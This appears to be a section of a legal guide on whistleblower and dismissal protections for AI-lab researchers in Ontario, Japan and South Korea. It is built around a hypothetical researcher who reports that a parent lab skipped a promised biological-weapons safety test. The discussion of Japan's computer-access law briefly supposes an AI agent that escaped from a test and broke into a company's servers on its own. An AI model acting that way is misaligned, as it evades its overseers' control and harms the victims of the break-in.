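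The corporate structure also causes her the same problem as under section 425.1. Her report must be about an act of the company that retaliated, or of someone acting on its behalf, but she works for the subsidiary and it was the parent that misled investors. Her best argument is that both companies employed her. Ontario courts accept that related companies can be common employers, but in *O'Reilly v ClearMRI* (2021) the Court of Appeal required evidence that the parties intended this. If the parent interviewed her, set her pay and managed her daily work, she has some of that evidence.

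Cassels' *The $5 Million Reprisal* (2025) describes the first judgment on section 121.6. McPherson was chief executive of Global, a group that sold education savings plans. The Commission had restricted the role of a former chief executive, Issam El-Bouji. In January 2019 the board stopped McPherson from supervising El-Bouji's daughter. McPherson warned that El-Bouji might regain influence through her, and asked for a confidential meeting with the independent directors. One director told him not to do anything he would regret, and in February the company dismissed him.

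Global blamed the dismissal on poor performance but could not produce minutes of the meeting where it said the board had made the decision. The judge held that a company breaks section 121.6 if the report played any part in the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The judge would also have found that it was the main reason in this case. Global had cited American cases to support a narrower test. Mondaq's *Ontario Superior Court of Justice Awards Over CA$5M in Damages* reports that the court found them unpersuasive, partly because many American states let employers dismiss staff at will.

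McPherson received about C$5.38 million, which was twice what he would have earned between his dismissal and the judgment more than six years later. The court did not deduct his earnings from other work. A court can also order reinstatement. Since June 2025 the maximum fine for breaking Ontario securities law has been C$10 million, but the whistleblower does not receive that money. The Commission runs a separate programme that pays informants up to C$5 million, according to Mondaq's *Ontario Securities Act Whistleblower Protections Pack a Punch*.

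### The federal competition and privacy statutes

Two federal statutes protect reports about a breach by the employer "or any other person", so they avoid the problem with the corporate structure. Both cover contractors as well as employees, but only for reports to a Canadian commissioner.

The Competition Act protects someone who, in good faith and with reasonable belief, tells the Commissioner of Competition about an offence under that Act. It is an offence to knowingly or recklessly mislead the public to promote a product, even if some of the people misled are outside Canada. A researcher could therefore report that the parent advertised the model to Canadian customers as fully tested when it knew it had skipped a test. Since 2024 the Competition Tribunal has been able to order a company to stop a reprisal and pay a penalty, though the penalty does not compensate the employee.

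The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy law for businesses, protects workers who report violations of the Act to the Privacy Commissioner. It can apply to a foreign company with a real and substantial connection to Canada. In *A.T. v Globe24h.com* (2017), the Federal Court applied it to a website run from Romania that republished Canadian court decisions. By the same reasoning, it could protect a report that the parent company trained its model in Texas on Canadians' medical records, but it would not protect a report about a missing weapons test. An employer that knowingly retaliates commits an offence punishable by a fine of up to C$100,000. A bill to replace this privacy law and add a federal AI statute died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but a later bill could change these rules.

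### When the suspected breach is of Californian law only

None of these Canadian statutes protects the researcher's report, however serious the danger, if the parent breached SB 53 by breaking the promise in its safety framework but did not mislead any Canadian customer or investor or misuse any Canadian's data. In London, the same email could be a protected disclosure, because the ERA covers breaches of foreign law and dangers anywhere in the world.

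Before reporting, a Toronto researcher should look for a Canadian breach connected with the same facts. She might ask what the lab told customers in Ontario about its testing, and whether it gave any investors there the same assurances. She should not invent a connection, since these statutes require an honest belief and most require a reasonable one. If she finds a real connection, she should state it in her report and send the report to the recipient specified in the relevant statute.

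### What wrongful dismissal adds

An Ontario employer can dismiss an employee without giving a reason if it provides enough notice or pay in place of notice. Otherwise, the employee can claim wrongful dismissal. Courts set the notice period based on the employee's age, length of service, type of job and chances of finding similar work. A valid contract clause can reduce it to the Employment Standards Act's minimum, which is at most eight weeks unless the employer dismisses 200 or more people within four weeks. The Act also gives some employees with five years' service a separate severance payment if the employer's payroll is large enough. Mondaq's *There's No Place Like Home* explains that the employer's worldwide payroll now counts, which helps staff in a lab's small Toronto office.

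Most dismissed employees sue for common-law notice instead of complaining to the labour ministry because the notice is often worth more, according to *Remedies for Reprisal*, by the lawyer Hamzo (2025). The amount depends on how long the employee would need to find another job, not on why she was dismissed. Suppose the researcher earns C$240,000 a year and a court sets her notice at three months. She would receive C$60,000, less whatever she earns elsewhere in those months, and must make reasonable efforts to find work. If she could instead prove a reprisal under the Securities Act and the court ruled two years after her dismissal, double pay for those two years would come to C$960,000.

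The reason for the dismissal can still matter in two ways. A court can award extra damages if the lab dismissed her dishonestly or too harshly, for instance by inventing complaints about her work. The lab may also try to avoid paying notice by claiming that disclosing confidential information was just cause to dismiss her. In *Merk v Ironworkers* (2005), a case under Saskatchewan's whistleblower law, the Supreme Court of Canada explained that reporting "up the ladder" inside an organisation before going outside it reconciles loyalty with the public interest. An internal report is therefore easier to defend than a leak, although Ontario has no equivalent statute.

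Her damages may also include shares that would have vested during the notice period. In *Matthews v Ocean Nutrition* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada awarded an employee a large incentive payment that fell due during his notice period, because the plan's terms did not clearly remove his right to it.

### When an Ontario court will hear a claim against the parent

The researcher can sue the Toronto subsidiary in Ontario without difficulty. To sue the parent there, she needs to show a connection between it and the province that the courts recognise. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Club Resorts Ltd. v. Van Breda* (2012). Morgan Van Breda suffered catastrophic injuries on a beach in Cuba, and Claude Charron died there while scuba diving. Their families sued in Ontario, and the Cayman Islands company that managed both hotels objected.

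The court wanted results to be predictable, so it replaced a broad inquiry into fairness with a list of connections. In a claim for a civil wrong, an Ontario court presumes that it has jurisdiction if:

- the defendant lives or has its home in the province;
- the defendant carries on business there;
- the wrong happened there;
- someone made a contract there that is connected with the dispute.

The claimant's own presence in Ontario is not enough. Van Breda's claim went ahead because of a contract made in Ontario, which Fasken, a Canadian law firm, describes as an employment contract. Charron's went ahead because the company carried on business in the province by promoting the resort there.

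A lab's parent company does not carry on business in Ontario merely because people there can open its website. The court required some actual presence, such as an office or regular visits, but did not decide whether online trade could ever be enough. If the parent's managers regularly work from the Toronto office, that is better evidence of presence than the number of Ontario subscribers to its chatbot.

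The employment contract is a weaker basis for suing the parent in Ontario than it looks, because the parent did not sign it. In *Sinclair v Venezia Turismo* (2025), a Canadian injured in a Venice water taxi had booked it through a credit card company's travel service in Ontario. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Ciao Ontario* reports that the Supreme Court refused jurisdiction over the Italian companies by five votes to four. Mondaq's *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo* explains that claimants must now connect each defendant with the province. Suing the subsidiary therefore does not automatically bring in the parent.

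The share agreement is with the parent, but an electronic contract is usually made where the person who made the offer receives the acceptance. If the researcher clicked "accept" in Toronto and the parent received her acceptance in San Francisco, the contract may have been made in California. She might do better to argue that the parent wrongfully caused the subsidiary to break her employment contract in Ontario, which requires an actual breach, such as a failure to give notice.

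Even when it has jurisdiction, the court can decline the case if the parent shows that another court is clearly more appropriate. The judge considers where the witnesses are, what a transfer would cost, and whether two courts might reach conflicting results. The parent would point out that its managers are in San Francisco. The researcher could reply that her claim against the subsidiary will continue in Toronto, and that it makes little sense for two courts to hear the same evidence.

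### When an Ontario court will refuse to enforce an arbitration clause

In 2017 David Heller, who delivered food through Uber's app, started a class action in Ontario claiming that he and other drivers were employees. *Uber Arbitration Clause Unconscionable* records that Uber's standard contract sent disputes to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands, with up-front fees of US$14,500. The fees were close to his annual income from the work.

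An arbitrator normally decides first whether an arbitration clause is valid. In *Uber v Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception because the fees could have prevented any arbitrator from deciding. It then held the clause unconscionable because Heller could not negotiate the contract, the contract did not mention the fees, and the clause made his rights unenforceable in practice. Raymer (2020), in *Uber's arbitration clause in contract with Ontario drivers is unconscionable, SCC rules*, notes that the majority did not decide whether the clause was also an unlawful attempt to contract out of the Employment Standards Act.

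A well-paid researcher might not get the same result. In *Irwin v Protiviti* (2022), the Ontario Court of Appeal let a consulting firm hold a highly paid employee to her arbitration clause. If the lab pays the arbitrator's fees and allows hearings by video, its clause looks much less like Uber's. It would help the researcher to keep evidence of what arbitration would cost her and whether she had a chance to negotiate or get advice.

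It also matters which contract contains the arbitration clause. Hers is in the share agreement, so it should not stop her from suing the subsidiary over her employment. For a reprisal claim, section 121.6 of the Securities Act lists both court and any arbitration the parties have agreed to, so she can argue that the choice is hers.

### The example researcher in Toronto

The researcher works in Ontario for an Ontario subsidiary, so provincial law covers her job. But she reported only to her manager, and only about a test that the parent had promised under California law. Section 425.1 and the two federal statutes do not cover that report, and the Securities Act covers it only if she also said that the parent had misled investors. Her realistic claim is against the subsidiary for notice pay, with extra damages if it lied about why it dismissed her.

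If the subsidiary dismisses her with immediate effect on 7 December 2026, these are the dates to work to:

| Step | Safest last day |
|---|---|
| Sue over a Securities Act reprisal that removed her from the project on 16 November | 16 November 2028 |
| Sue for wrongful dismissal or a Securities Act reprisal by dismissal | 7 December 2028 |
| Complain to the labour ministry about unpaid statutory notice or severance pay | 7 December 2028 |

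In Ontario, she generally has two years to sue from when she discovers the claim. If the subsidiary had told her in November that her job would end in December, she should count the two years from November. She also needs to choose between the ministry and the court before filing. An employee who asks the ministry for termination or severance pay cannot also sue for wrongful dismissal over the same job loss unless she withdraws the complaint within two weeks.

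The lab may set a much shorter deadline by offering a severance package that expires within days. To accept it, she will usually have to sign a release of all claims, possibly including claims against the parent company or over the shares, so she should have a lawyer read the release before she signs.

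## Staff in Tokyo

An employer in Japan cannot dismiss an employee just by paying her, as one in Ontario usually can. Under Article 16 of the Labour Contracts Act, a dismissal is void unless it has objectively reasonable grounds and is appropriate by the general standards of society. If the dismissal is void, she is still legally employed and can claim her wages. The Whistleblower Protection Act gives stronger protection but covers far fewer reports. Article 16 applies whatever the employee reported, so a Tokyo researcher can rely on it when the whistleblower statute does not cover her.

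### What changed on 1 December 2026

Japan amended its Whistleblower Protection Act in June 2025. The general start date for the amendments is 1 December 2026, according to the Consumer Affairs Agency (2026), which administers the Act, and the Agency's handbook on the amended Act, *公益通報ハンドブック*.

The Act covers employees, agency workers, company officers and people who left within the past year. The amendments added freelancers. None of the definitions refers to nationality, and an employer can be any company, organisation or individual in business. Both a Japanese subsidiary and an American lab that directly employs someone in Tokyo therefore fit the wording.

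The most useful change for employees is a new presumption in civil court. If an employer dismisses or formally disciplines an employee within a year of a protected report, the court presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. For a report to an outsider, the year runs from the day the employer learned of it. The Act also forbids informal retaliation, such as removing a researcher from a project, but the presumption does not cover it, so the researcher has to prove that the report was the reason.

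Dismissing or disciplining an employee because of a protected report is now a crime. An individual faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000, and a company faces a fine of up to ¥30 million. According to the handbook, the individual penalty can apply to people who were substantially involved in the decision. Prosecutors could argue that this includes a manager in San Francisco, since the dismissal took effect in Tokyo. But the extradition treaty with the United States requires an offence punishable by more than a year in prison, so they could hardly bring the manager to Japan, and the subsidiary is the more realistic defendant.

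The amendments also address "factors that discourage whistleblowing disclosure", according to Japanese Law Translation's *Act Partially Amending the Whistleblower Protection Act (summary)*. Without a legitimate reason, an employer may not ask staff to agree not to make a report covered by the Act, and such an agreement is void. The employer also may not try to find out who made such a report.

### A report must concern a listed Japanese law

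Japan's whistleblower law, like South Korea's, covers reports about breaches of laws on a set list, which had 509 laws on 1 June 2026. To be protected, a report must be about a breach that someone has committed or is about to commit, and the breach must carry a criminal penalty or an administrative fine.

An employee can report a breach that is not immediately punishable if it could eventually lead to a penalty. In the handbook's example, a company breaks food-labelling standards. The authorities first instruct it to comply, then order it to, and only breaching the order is a crime. An employee can still report the original labelling failure.

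Even a serious breach of California's SB 53 is not on the list. Danger alone can be enough for protection in Britain, but not in Japan. Japan's Penal Code is on the list, and it punishes people who cause death or injury through negligence at work. But when a company has not run a biological weapons test, no one has yet been injured as a result, and a researcher would struggle to show that such a crime was about to happen.

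She therefore has to look for a Japanese offence in the same facts. Three listed laws seem relevant to AI labs, but each has limits:

- The law against misleading representations could apply if the lab advertised the model to Japanese consumers as fully tested when it was not. If the lab made the claim only to business customers, she should look at the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which is also on the list.
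- The Copyright Act generally does not govern copying that takes place in Texas. Even for training in Japan, it allows a good deal of copying for data analysis.
- The law against unauthorised computer access could cover a break-in at a Japanese company's servers. But the offence requires intent, so a report that an AI agent escaped from a test and broke in by itself might not qualify.

### Training abroad on personal information from Japan

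The Act on the Protection of Personal Information is a better test of whether training in Texas can break Japanese law, because it expressly applies to some conduct abroad. Under Article 171, it covers a business that handles personal information abroad if the information is about people in Japan and the handling is connected with supplying goods or services to people in Japan.

Suppose the parent company buys medical records from a Japanese health app and uses them in Texas to train a chatbot that it sells in Japan. Japanese law generally requires consent before a business acquires sensitive information such as a medical history. If the patients never consented and no exception applies, the parent has probably broken the law, even though its servers and engineers are in America.

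The whistleblower statute also covers this breach. The Personal Information Protection Commission can recommend that a business correct a breach of the consent rule and, if the business does not, order it to do so. Disobeying the order is a crime. As with the food labels, the researcher can report the original breach without waiting for an order.

The Commission has already applied these rules to an American lab. In June 2023 it publicly warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information for machine learning without consent. The Commission did not find that OpenAI had broken the law, but it evidently thought it had authority over the company even though the training took place abroad.

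The argument is weaker if the lab offers nothing in Japan, because Article 171 requires a connection with goods or services supplied there. It fails if the data contained no personal information about people in Japan. The Commission has proposed relaxing the consent rule for some AI development, so a researcher should check the current text before relying on it.

### Whether the AI Promotion Act adds a punishable duty

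Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 does not help a whistleblower in Tokyo, because it has no penalties. It encourages the use of AI and allows the government to investigate providers and give them guidance, but a provider that ignores it commits no offence.

On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to Japan's AI law and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a report by the news agency Jiji Press. The government had not yet submitted the bill to parliament.

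Even if the bill passes, a report will be protected only if the AI law is on the list and the breach could lead to a penalty. A researcher who found that her lab had skipped a promised test of the model's hacking abilities might then have a case. It is unclear whether the duty in the outline would help someone who reported that a lab had not tested whether its model could help make biological weapons.

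### Misconduct at a foreign parent

A report of a breach of a listed law is protected only if it concerns the business the whistleblower works for, or someone acting in that business, such as an officer, employee or agent. For an ordinary employee, that business is her employer, which in the example is the Tokyo subsidiary and not the parent.

The basic questions and answers in the handbook do not cover foreign parents, foreign employers or employees posted overseas, so she has to argue from the wording of the Act. One argument uses Article 2, which also lets her report breaches by another business if her employer does work for it under a contract and she takes part in that work. The handbook's examples include suppliers, cleaning firms and consultants, but the Act's wording does not exclude companies in the same group.

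Multinationals often have services agreements between parent and subsidiary. A Tokyo subsidiary may, for example, do research for its American parent and have its costs reimbursed. If an employee evaluates models under that agreement, she has a good argument that the parent is a business she serves. If the subsidiary only sells subscriptions to Japanese customers and she works on those sales, the argument depends on whether it sells them under a contract with the parent. She may never have seen the agreement, but the subsidiary's accounts or her job description may mention it.

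Staff employed directly by the American parent company avoid this difficulty. Staff hired through an employer of record may avoid it too, if the arrangement legally counts as supplying agency workers. They can then report breaches by the lab that directs their work, and the Act forbids the lab from ending the supply contract or asking for a replacement because of the report.

### Whom she can tell

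The Act covers reports to three groups of recipients, with stricter conditions for reports to outsiders. To report internally, an employee only has to think that a listed breach has occurred or is about to. She can tell her manager or an outside recipient the employer has designated, such as a law firm or a hotline for the whole group. As in Britain, a report to the parent's hotline therefore counts as internal if the subsidiary has told its staff to use it, and someone whose only manager works for the parent should copy in a local director.

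The second group is the authorities with power to act on the breach. To report to one of them, she needs either reasonable grounds to believe the breach occurred, such as documents or credible testimony, or a signed written statement explaining why she believes it did and why the authority should act. The natural recipient for a report about the medical records is the Personal Information Protection Commission.

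The Act defines these authorities as bodies of Japan's national or local government, so California's Attorney General and the EU's AI Office do not qualify. A report to either would have to fit the third group, which covers anyone a whistleblower needs to tell in order to prevent the breach or limit the harm. This group can include journalists and consumer groups, and it might include METR.

For this group, she needs reasonable grounds for believing in the breach and one further justification, such as good reason to expect retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or to believe that people's lives are in immediate danger. Another justification is that she reported internally in writing and heard nothing about an investigation for 20 days. If she wrote to the Tokyo subsidiary on 2 November 2026, she should wait until at least 23 November before relying on its silence.

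### Reports outside the Act

According to the handbook, other laws, including Article 16 of the Labour Contracts Act, may still protect a report that falls outside the whistleblower Act. Courts were already deciding such cases before the whistleblower Act took effect in 2006. In a 2003 case about the Osaka Izumi consumer cooperative, employees had accused its leaders of using the organisation for private benefit. The court considered whether the employees had good reason to believe the accusations, whether they were acting in the public interest, and whether their methods were acceptable.

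None of these factors depends on a list of laws. A researcher who carefully reports a missing safety test to the people responsible for it has a strong argument that the report is not a reasonable ground for dismissal. Her argument would be weaker if she posted the parent company's confidential test results online. Article 16 does not give her the one-year presumption or expose her employer to the new criminal penalties, but the employer still needs to show a good reason for dismissing her.

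This protection does not cover resignation, so an employer may offer severance pay and press her to sign a resignation letter instead of dismissing her. If she wants to keep her claim, she should take advice before signing.

### When the contract chooses American law

The San Francisco company might employ the researcher directly in Tokyo, under a contract governed by Californian law. California generally allows an employer to dismiss someone without giving a reason, so she could lose the protection of Article 16 through this choice of law.

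Article 12 of Japan's Act on General Rules for Application of Laws lets an employee rely on particular mandatory rules from the law most closely connected with the employment contract, even if the contract chooses another country's law. A court presumes that this is the law of the place where the employee works, which for staff in Tokyo is Japanese law. If the job has no identifiable place of work, the court looks instead to the location of the office that hired the employee.

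She gets this protection only if she tells her employer which mandatory rules she wants to apply. She can do this after the dispute has begun, including during the court case. Asking for "Japanese law" in general may be too vague, so she should name Article 16 of the Labour Contracts Act and, if her report qualifies, Article 3 of the Whistleblower Protection Act.

Article 3 should count as a mandatory rule because it makes retaliatory dismissals void, and employers could easily defeat its purpose if a contract could exclude it. The presumption about dismissals within a year should also apply, since it is in the same article and exists to help courts apply that rule. The employer might argue that a presumption is a matter of court procedure, but that argument would make little difference in Tokyo, where the court follows Japanese procedure.

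She can also argue that Article 3 applies even if she does not invoke it. Japanese courts treat some rules as so important to public policy that they override a foreign governing law. In the *International Air Service* case of 1965, the Tokyo District Court applied Japanese protections for union activity to the dismissal of an American pilot, although American law governed his contract. The new criminal penalties strengthen the case that Article 3 is one of these rules. However, Article 3's civil remedies protect an individual employee, which is the purpose of Article 12, and a court could reasonably leave her to use Article 12 instead. Naming the rules in a letter takes almost no effort, so she should not rely on the broader argument alone.

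The Japanese rule keeps its limits when it applies through Article 12, so a breach of SB 53 does not count as a breach of a listed law just because an employee invokes Article 3.

The place of work also matters for someone posted abroad. A Tokyo employee who spends three months in San Francisco and then returns can still say that she normally works in Japan. After a permanent transfer, the presumption would point to California, and Article 12 would probably no longer help her override a Californian governing-law clause. If her contract has a Japanese governing-law clause, she can argue that Japanese law's civil protections still apply to her as part of the contract, but she would be relying on that clause, not on any statement in the Whistleblower Protection Act that it applies abroad.

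### Which claims a Tokyo court can hear

A clause choosing Californian courts is even less of an obstacle. Under Article 3-4 of the Code of Civil Procedure, an employee can sue her employer in Japan if Japan is the place of work under the contract, even if the employer has no office there. Under Article 3-7, an advance agreement to use a foreign court does not remove that right unless she sues in that court or relies on the agreement when the employer sues her.

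An agreement made when the job ends is an exception, but it can name only the courts of the country where the employee was working at that time. A severance agreement with a Tokyo researcher could therefore name Japanese courts but not American ones. If the lab had transferred her to San Francisco before ending the job, the agreement could name American courts, though normally only as an option alongside Japan's.

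These rules cover claims against an employer, so if the Tokyo subsidiary employs the researcher, she needs another basis for suing the parent or the manager. She could claim that they committed a civil wrong in Japan, for instance by inventing performance problems so that the subsidiary would dismiss her. Japanese courts can hear such a claim if the harm occurred in Japan and was foreseeable there, and Japanese law would normally govern it. They can also hear closely connected claims against several defendants together. A judge can still decline the case in special circumstances, for example if the location of the evidence would make a trial in Japan unfair, but such circumstances are harder to argue when the same court has to examine the dismissal anyway.

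### The example researcher in Tokyo

The researcher works in Tokyo for a Japanese subsidiary, so Japanese law covers her job and a Tokyo court can hear her claim. But the Whistleblower Protection Act very probably does not protect her report, which said only that the parent had broken a promise enforceable in California. Her main claim is that her dismissal is void under Article 16. That claim is considerably better than the claim for notice pay she would have in Toronto.

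If she also reported that the parent had trained the model on Japanese patients' records without consent, and she worked on the model under a services agreement between the two companies, she could rely on the Act as well. The lab might reply that it dismissed her for complaining about the missing test and not for mentioning the records, but because of the presumption, it would have to prove this.

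Whether the presumption applies depends on the transitional rules, because she made her report on 2 November 2026, before the amendments took effect, and the subsidiary dismissed her on 7 December, after they did. If she repeated the report in writing between 1 and 7 December, both that report and the dismissal fall under the amended Act. Otherwise, she can still use the older ban on dismissing someone for a protected report, but she may have to prove why she was dismissed.

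She can start in the labour tribunal, a court procedure that normally takes no more than three hearings and often ends in a settlement. If either side objects to the tribunal's decision, the case becomes an ordinary lawsuit. Japan has no short deadline like Britain's for challenging a dismissal, but claims for unpaid wages expire after three years, and a long silence could suggest that she accepted losing her job. She should promptly tell the subsidiary in writing that she considers the dismissal void and is ready to work.

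## Staff in Seoul

A researcher in Seoul, like one in Tokyo, can rely on a whistleblower statute that covers only some reports and an employment law that restricts dismissal regardless of what she reported. But South Korea's main restrictions on dismissal do not apply to workplaces with fewer than five employees, and a foreign company's staff abroad do not count towards the five. If the Seoul office has only three employees, the whistleblower statute may be her only real protection.

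### What the Korean whistleblower Act covers

The Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act lets anyone make a report and forbids anyone from retaliating for it. It sets no minimum size for the employer, and its wording does not exclude foreign staff or employers.

The Act does not specify whether it covers jobs outside Korea. If a disaster or similar event stops someone from applying for protection on time, they get 14 more days, or 30 if they apply from abroad, so the legislature evidently expected some applicants to be overseas. This provision might help a Seoul employee who loses her job during a business trip, but it is weak evidence that the Act protects someone whose job is in California.

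Like the Japanese Act, the Korean one protects only reports about breaches of listed laws. Under Article 2, the breach must be a crime under a law in the Act's annex, or grounds for certain administrative sanctions under one, such as fines or corrective orders. A breach can therefore qualify even if nobody could go to prison for it. An employee can report a breach that has happened or is likely to happen. She loses protection if she could have known that her report was false, or if she demanded money in connection with it.

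Even when the Act's annex lists a law, only some reports may be protected. *③학교 비리 알려도 보호 못 받아…'공익신고자'의 높은 문턱* (Song, 2026) describes two private-school teachers who exposed problems at their schools but did not qualify as whistleblowers under the Act. The annex has included the Private School Act since 2021, but whether a report qualifies depends on which law the conduct broke. A report that a school misused its accounts can qualify, while one about corrupt hiring or admissions may not.

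### Whether the AI Basic Act is on the list

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A report that a lab broke this law is protected only if the whistleblower Act's annex lists the law, and there is no good reason to assume it does. The annex grew from 180 laws in 2011 to 471 in 2023, according to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission's *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), a commentary by the government body that administers the whistleblower Act. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, so it cannot have been one of the 471.

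New laws are not added to the annex automatically. Before relying on the AI Basic Act, a researcher should check that its full Korean name, 인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법, appears in the annex in force on the day she reports. If it doesn't, she needs to find another law in the annex that the same conduct breaches.

Two such laws are the Personal Information Protection Act and the Fair Labeling and Advertising Act. The first could cover a report that the parent company trained its model on Korean users' conversations without a lawful basis. The second could cover a report that the lab told Korean consumers it had run a safety test when it had not. Korea's privacy regulator has already penalized an American lab, fining OpenAI ₩3.6 million in 2023 for failing to promptly report a leak that exposed the data of 687 users in Korea.

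### When the AI Basic Act applies to training in America

The AI Basic Act is much clearer about conduct abroad than the whistleblower Act. Littler's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law* explains that the AI Basic Act applies to activities outside the country that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. Training a model in Texas does not exempt a lab from the Act if the lab sells access to the model in Seoul.

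The safety duties most relevant to the example researcher apply to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies operating such systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. As under the EU's rules, the lab may not breach these duties by skipping the promised biological weapons test if it assessed the same risk another way.

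According to Chambers, the Ministry can investigate after a report or complaint and order a company to stop or correct a breach. Fines usually come later. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) says that a company that breaches the rules on "high-impact" AI, such as some systems used in medicine or hiring, is fined up to ₩30 million (about $20,000) only if it ignores a corrective order.

The Ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year before it starts investigations or imposes corrective orders and fines, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The better reading is that the duties already apply and the Ministry has only chosen not to enforce them for now. But a lab could argue that a breach during this period is not yet grounds for a sanction, so a report about it cannot qualify under the whistleblower Act. A researcher dismissed in December 2026 might have to defeat that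 argument to be protected.

The AI Basic Act requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea. The US government's International Trade Administration lists three thresholds, any one of which can be enough: total revenue of ₩1 trillion in the previous year, revenue of ₩10 billion from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. The representative gives the Ministry someone in Korea to deal with, and the law treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own. But the appointment does not make the representative the researcher's employer.

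These rules may soon change. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and supervise models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Its sponsors think the current law is too weak on such models.

### How the result changes if the model is not offered in Korea

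The parent may have broken the AI Basic Act if it offers its Texas-trained model to Korean customers, the model is above the threshold, and the missing test left a serious risk unassessed. If the AI Basic Act is in the annex, the whistleblower Act should protect a report of the breach, because a breach that could lead to a corrective order is enough. If it is not, the Ministry can still use the report, but the whistleblower Act does not protect the researcher.

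If the lab keeps the model out of Korea, the AI Basic Act probably does not apply to it. The provision on conduct abroad refers to the Korean market and users, which do not include people in Seoul who might be killed in an attack planned with the model. Colleagues' use of the model in the Seoul office does not clearly help the researcher either. Lee (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company does not become an AI business operator under the Act merely by using AI for its own internal work.

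False advertising to Korean consumers also becomes unlikely if there is nothing to sell them. A breach of privacy law is still possible, for example if the parent trained the new model on conversations it had collected from Korean users of an older chatbot. Otherwise, her report is about a broken promise in America, which the Korean whistleblower Act does not cover.

### Who can receive the report

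A protected report can go to:

- the head or employer of the person or organisation responsible for the breach;
- a government body that supervises or regulates the matter;
- the police or prosecutors;
- the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission;
- a member of the National Assembly, or certain public bodies named in the Act's enforcement decree.

An email to a journalist, a trade union or METR does not qualify. A report to California's Attorney General does not qualify either, because the listed government bodies are Korean.

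If the parent company broke the law, the first recipient appears from the law's wording to be the head of the parent, not the director of the Seoul subsidiary. The researcher in the example told a manager who works for the parent. She can argue that he was a proper recipient, because Korean employment law treats managers who act for a business in staff matters as employers, but writing to the heads of both companies would have been safer.

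The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission is the simplest choice because it can receive a report about any listed law. A lawyer can also file there for an employee without naming her, under a procedure in the Act as amended in March 2024. *Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers*, an English leaflet from the Commission, explains that the law does not treat a whistleblower as having broken a duty of confidentiality, even if her report contains confidential information from work. An employment contract cannot forbid protected reports.

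### What the Commission can order

An employee who makes a report has to apply separately to the Commission for protection, as Jeong (2026) notes in *복기왕 국회의원, 공익신고 뒤 '혼자 버티는 구조' 바꾼다*, an article on a bill that would link the two steps. If she succeeds, the Commission can order the employer to reinstate her, pay her lost wages, and cancel other measures such as her removal from a project. It can impose a charge of up to ₩30 million on anyone who does not comply, and can repeat the charge. She can also apply before any retaliation occurs if she has good reason to expect it.

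The Act presumes that any retaliation within two years of a report happened because of the report. The Commission's commentary cites a Seoul High Court ruling that makes this presumption hard to rebut. The employer has to show a clear reason why it would have acted even if none of the events surrounding the report had occurred. A lab would not meet this standard by saying it dismissed the researcher over the arguments that followed her report.

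Park (2026) reports in *부패·공익신고 늘지만 보호 신청 인용은 6% 남짓…80%는 '종결'* that the Commission granted only slightly more than 6 per cent of protection requests from January 2024 to August 2026. These figures combine this Act with a separate scheme for reporting corruption, and they don't show how many of the requests had merit. Kim (2026) reports in *부패·공익신고자 신변보호 요청, 최근 9개월간 108건* that cases rose from 169 in 2021 to 639 in 2025. In 2025 the Commission missed its 90-day legal limit in 106 cases, and one case took 942 days.

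### Whether the Commission can act against the American parent

The Act forbids "anyone" to retaliate, so its wording could cover the parent company and the manager in San Francisco. The Commission addresses its orders to whoever took the measure against the employee, and in principle it could name either of them.

Enforcement is harder than the law's wording suggests. Only the Seoul subsidiary can restore a job at the subsidiary. The Commission, a Korean government body, cannot seize money in California, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. An order against the subsidiary is therefore much more useful than one against the American parent, even if the decision was made in San Francisco. If the American company employs the researcher directly, the order should be against that company, and the authorities can pursue its bank accounts or other property in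 Korea.

Dismissing someone for a protected report is also a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to ₩30 million. As in Japan, prosecutors could claim authority over the manager but would struggle to have him extradited, because South Korea's treaty with the United States requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and most American retaliation law is civil. A whistleblower can also seek up to three times her losses in court, which gives her a reason to consider suing the parent company.

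### Why a small Seoul office has less protection

Under the Labour Standards Act, an employer needs just cause to dismiss an employee and has to prove it. The employee can ask a Labour Relations Commission, which is separate from the Anti-Corruption Commission, to order reinstatement. She can do this even if she made no protected disclosure, so a careful report about a missing American test can help her show that the lab had no good reason to dismiss her. According to HSF Kramer, these protections exclude businesses that ordinarily have fewer than five employees.

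An American company with thousands of staff and one employee in Seoul tested this limit. The company sold oil and gas machinery and had no Korean subsidiary or branch, so the employee worked from an affiliate's Seoul office, according to Shin & Kim's case note. In 2020 the company told the employee that the contract had expired. The Seoul High Court counted the company's staff abroad as well as its employee in Korea and held that the dismissal rules applied.

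The Supreme Court overturned that in *2023두46074 부당해고구제재심판정취소* (2024). It held that, as a rule, only staff in Korea count. Under the Act, working conditions are set and dismissals judged separately for each workplace, and Korean law does not normally govern a foreign company's employees abroad. The court agreed with the employee that Korean employment law, not Delaware law, applied to the job, but Korean law excluded the workplace because it had only one employee.

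A small office can sometimes pass the threshold if its staff are counted together with those of another company in the group. In *2023두57876 부당해고구제재심판정취소* (2024), decided on the same day, an accountant worked for a Korean hotel-booking company with three employees, and a Dubai company in the same group had a Korean branch with six. The court counted all nine as one workplace because they shared an office and appeared on one organisation chart, and the Dubai company's managers dealt with leave, discipline and pay for both. Separate companies normally count separately, and a parent's ordinary control over a subsidiary is not enough to change that.

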